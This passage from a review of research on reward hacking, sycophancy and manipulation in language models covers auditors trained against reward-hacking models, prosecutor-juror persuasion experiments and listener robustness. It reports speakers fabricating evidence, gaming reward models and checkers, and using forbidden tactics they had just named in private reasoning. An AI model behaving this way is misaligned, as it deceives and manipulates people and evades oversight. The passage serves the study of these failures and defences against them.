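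Each factor has a drawback. Raising the detector's catch rate from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers, and reviewers have to examine every alarm. Methods with less exploration usually produce less capable models, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models will accept strong drift penalties.

The experiment also counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the information in the conversation, so the results don't show whether a detector would catch selective truths or emotional pressure. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the speaker has adapted to the one used in training.

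### Training an auditor against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues tried to prepare their detector for a speaker that adapts. They trained one model, the hacker, to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A second model, the auditor, used the reward model's internal activity to learn to tell the hacker's exploits from good answers. The hacker was also rewarded for escaping detection, so the auditor had to keep learning new exploits.

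They then froze the auditor and used it to train a new speaker, with the reward

adjusted reward = original reward × A^γ

where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely it cuts the reward for suspicious ones. In one test, A averaged 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. If γ is 2, an answer with the first value keeps 79% of its reward and an answer with the second keeps about 4%.

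With the auditor, the Llama model gave in to mistaken users in 36.4% of cases, close to the rate before reinforcement learning. Its helpfulness score was 78.6, almost as high as without any safeguard. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers helped less, leaving the rate at 43.1%.

A further test examined whether an auditor trained on one kind of exploit could reduce others.

| Auditor's training task | Giving in to mistaken users | Answer length (tokens) | Exploiting programming tests |
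|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Programming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length, but less well to or from programming. Hacking transferred too. Training a hacker only to exploit programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

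This method achieved better results than a drift penalty, but it has more requirements. Developers need access to the internals of a reward model that stays fixed, and Beigi and colleagues used known measures of quality to confirm their examples of good answers. The auditor also stays fixed while the new speaker trains. It missed 5% to 9% of exploits, and a longer or more exploratory training run might teach the speaker to concentrate on those. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it.

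### Safeguards for a persuasion reward

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a speaker for changing a listener's mind during a conversation, which none of the experiments above did. The speaker played a prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, and a frozen language model played a juror who reported a probability of conviction. The reward was the rise in that probability over three exchanges. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the experimenters could use a model to identify any evidence the speaker made up.

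When it faced a sceptical juror, the speaker invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six after 100 training steps. This supports the pessimistic view more strongly than the earlier persuasion experiments did, because the increase is large and the experimenters knew what evidence the speaker had. Invented evidence and pressure on the juror were associated with larger changes in belief, but so were logical arguments.

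Wei and colleagues then tested several safeguards on speakers with four billion and eight billion parameters. They gave the speaker a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, trained it on clean examples, or subtracted 0.3 from its reward for each unacceptable tactic, out of a possible 11, that an AI checker found. The table shows the change in the number of unacceptable tactics per case.

| Safeguard | When measured | Smaller speaker | Larger speaker |
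|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Instructions and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Instructions, examples and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without penalties, the benefits of instructions and examples faded as the speaker trained for persuasion. The speaker sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it.

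The penalties had a lasting effect but made the speaker less persuasive. Training on persuasion alone increased the smaller speaker's effect on the juror by 76% and the larger one's by 132%, but with instructions and penalties the increase was only about a quarter. Adding the clean examples raised it to 31% for the smaller speaker and 48.5% for the larger one. A speaker could also still benefit from fabrication if the reward for persuasion exceeded the penalty. The juror started at a probability of 0.1, so a fabrication that raised it by more than 0.3 would still have been worthwhile. This may help explain why the penalties reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts.

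The same AI checker assigned the penalties and measured the decline, so some of the decline could come from tactics that the checker no longer recognised, similar to the subtler manipulation that got past the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Wei and colleagues also trained the speaker to recognise fabricated evidence, since ordinary persuasion training had made it worse at this. It learned to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. The speaker also needed an incentive to avoid fabrications.

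### Making the listener harder to fool

A listener that rejected bad arguments would remove the reward for making them, but if it also rejected good ones, the speaker would gain nothing from honesty. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist false claims and accept true ones. Two language models discussed trivia questions, and software explored several possible replies at each turn. Replies of either kind were used as good examples for training if they led to more correct answers later in the conversation.

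| Training of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

In a smaller model with balanced training, the decision to switch answers depended almost entirely on how plausible the two answers were to the model. Such a listener can resist a false claim that conflicts with its existing knowledge, but it has little protection on unfamiliar subjects.

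Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found a similar limit. They measured an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy after three rounds of misleading arguments. Balanced training raised it from 4.2% to 76.5% on safety questions, but only from 1.3% to 9.9% on harder questions that required specialist knowledge. Training the model only to resist gave higher accuracy on both sets of questions, but the model then accepted just 1.2% of valid corrections on the safety questions.

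Newer models are better listeners, though not all of them. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models both when their answers were right and when they were wrong. They measured how well each model told the two situations apart with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of valid corrections the model accepts, F is the share of false ones it accepts, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that accepts 80% of valid corrections and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.68. If a warning lowers these shares to 50% and 5%, d′ is 1.64. The model gives in less often, but it is no better at recognising when it should.

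Two versions of GPT-6 scored between 1.5 and 1.8. Four of the other models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 gave in so often that its score meant little. Five of the seven models were more likely to give in when the user cited a book they couldn't consult. Telling the models to recheck an answer before changing it improved discrimination only for Llama. With that instruction, when users claimed authority, Llama accepted 11% of false corrections, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid ones, down from 99%.

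The same models did much better when they had something reliable to check. As customer-service agents, five of the seven never changed an account for an unverified user, however hard the user pressed, because the system showed them whether the user had passed verification. Reliable information from outside the conversation may therefore protect a listener more than a general warning.

*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that six leading models followed malicious advisers even though they could assess the advisers' intentions when asked. One of the researchers' remedies was to ask the model to assess those intentions explicitly before acting.

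None of these experiments trained a speaker against the improved listener, so they don't show whether the speaker would learn to be more honest. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a listener who is only more resistant could make the speaker less honest. After training with a neutral juror, the speaker fabricated evidence in 73% of cases. After training with a juror who started out sceptical, and who was harder to persuade but no better at spotting fabrications, it did so in nearly all cases.

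A better AI listener may also differ from the people a speaker will eventually address. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotion, than people did. People are also fallible listeners. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models often persuaded participants to accept false answers to science questions, and feedback about the models' past accuracy only partly protected them.

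### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can also test a finished speaker on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to the model, which was secretly promoting one option, and others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in some conversations, while in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

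An AI checker looked for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate people and 8.8% when it wasn't. The model influenced people's policy views more than the cards did, but the instructions to manipulate made no significant difference. In the supplement conversations, the instructions led more people to switch sides. Counting manipulative techniques is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so developers may need to repeat such tests in each place where they offer a model.

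The study did not measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. It also tested the model after training, when fixing a problem may require changing the reward and retraining the model.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. As Akbulut and colleagues note, these bans apply only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The article prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but doesn't regulate training rewards as such. A company could therefore reward a speaker for misleading a simulated user in an experiment, but it could not lawfully offer the resulting system in the EU if it manipulated people in the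 ways the article prohibits.
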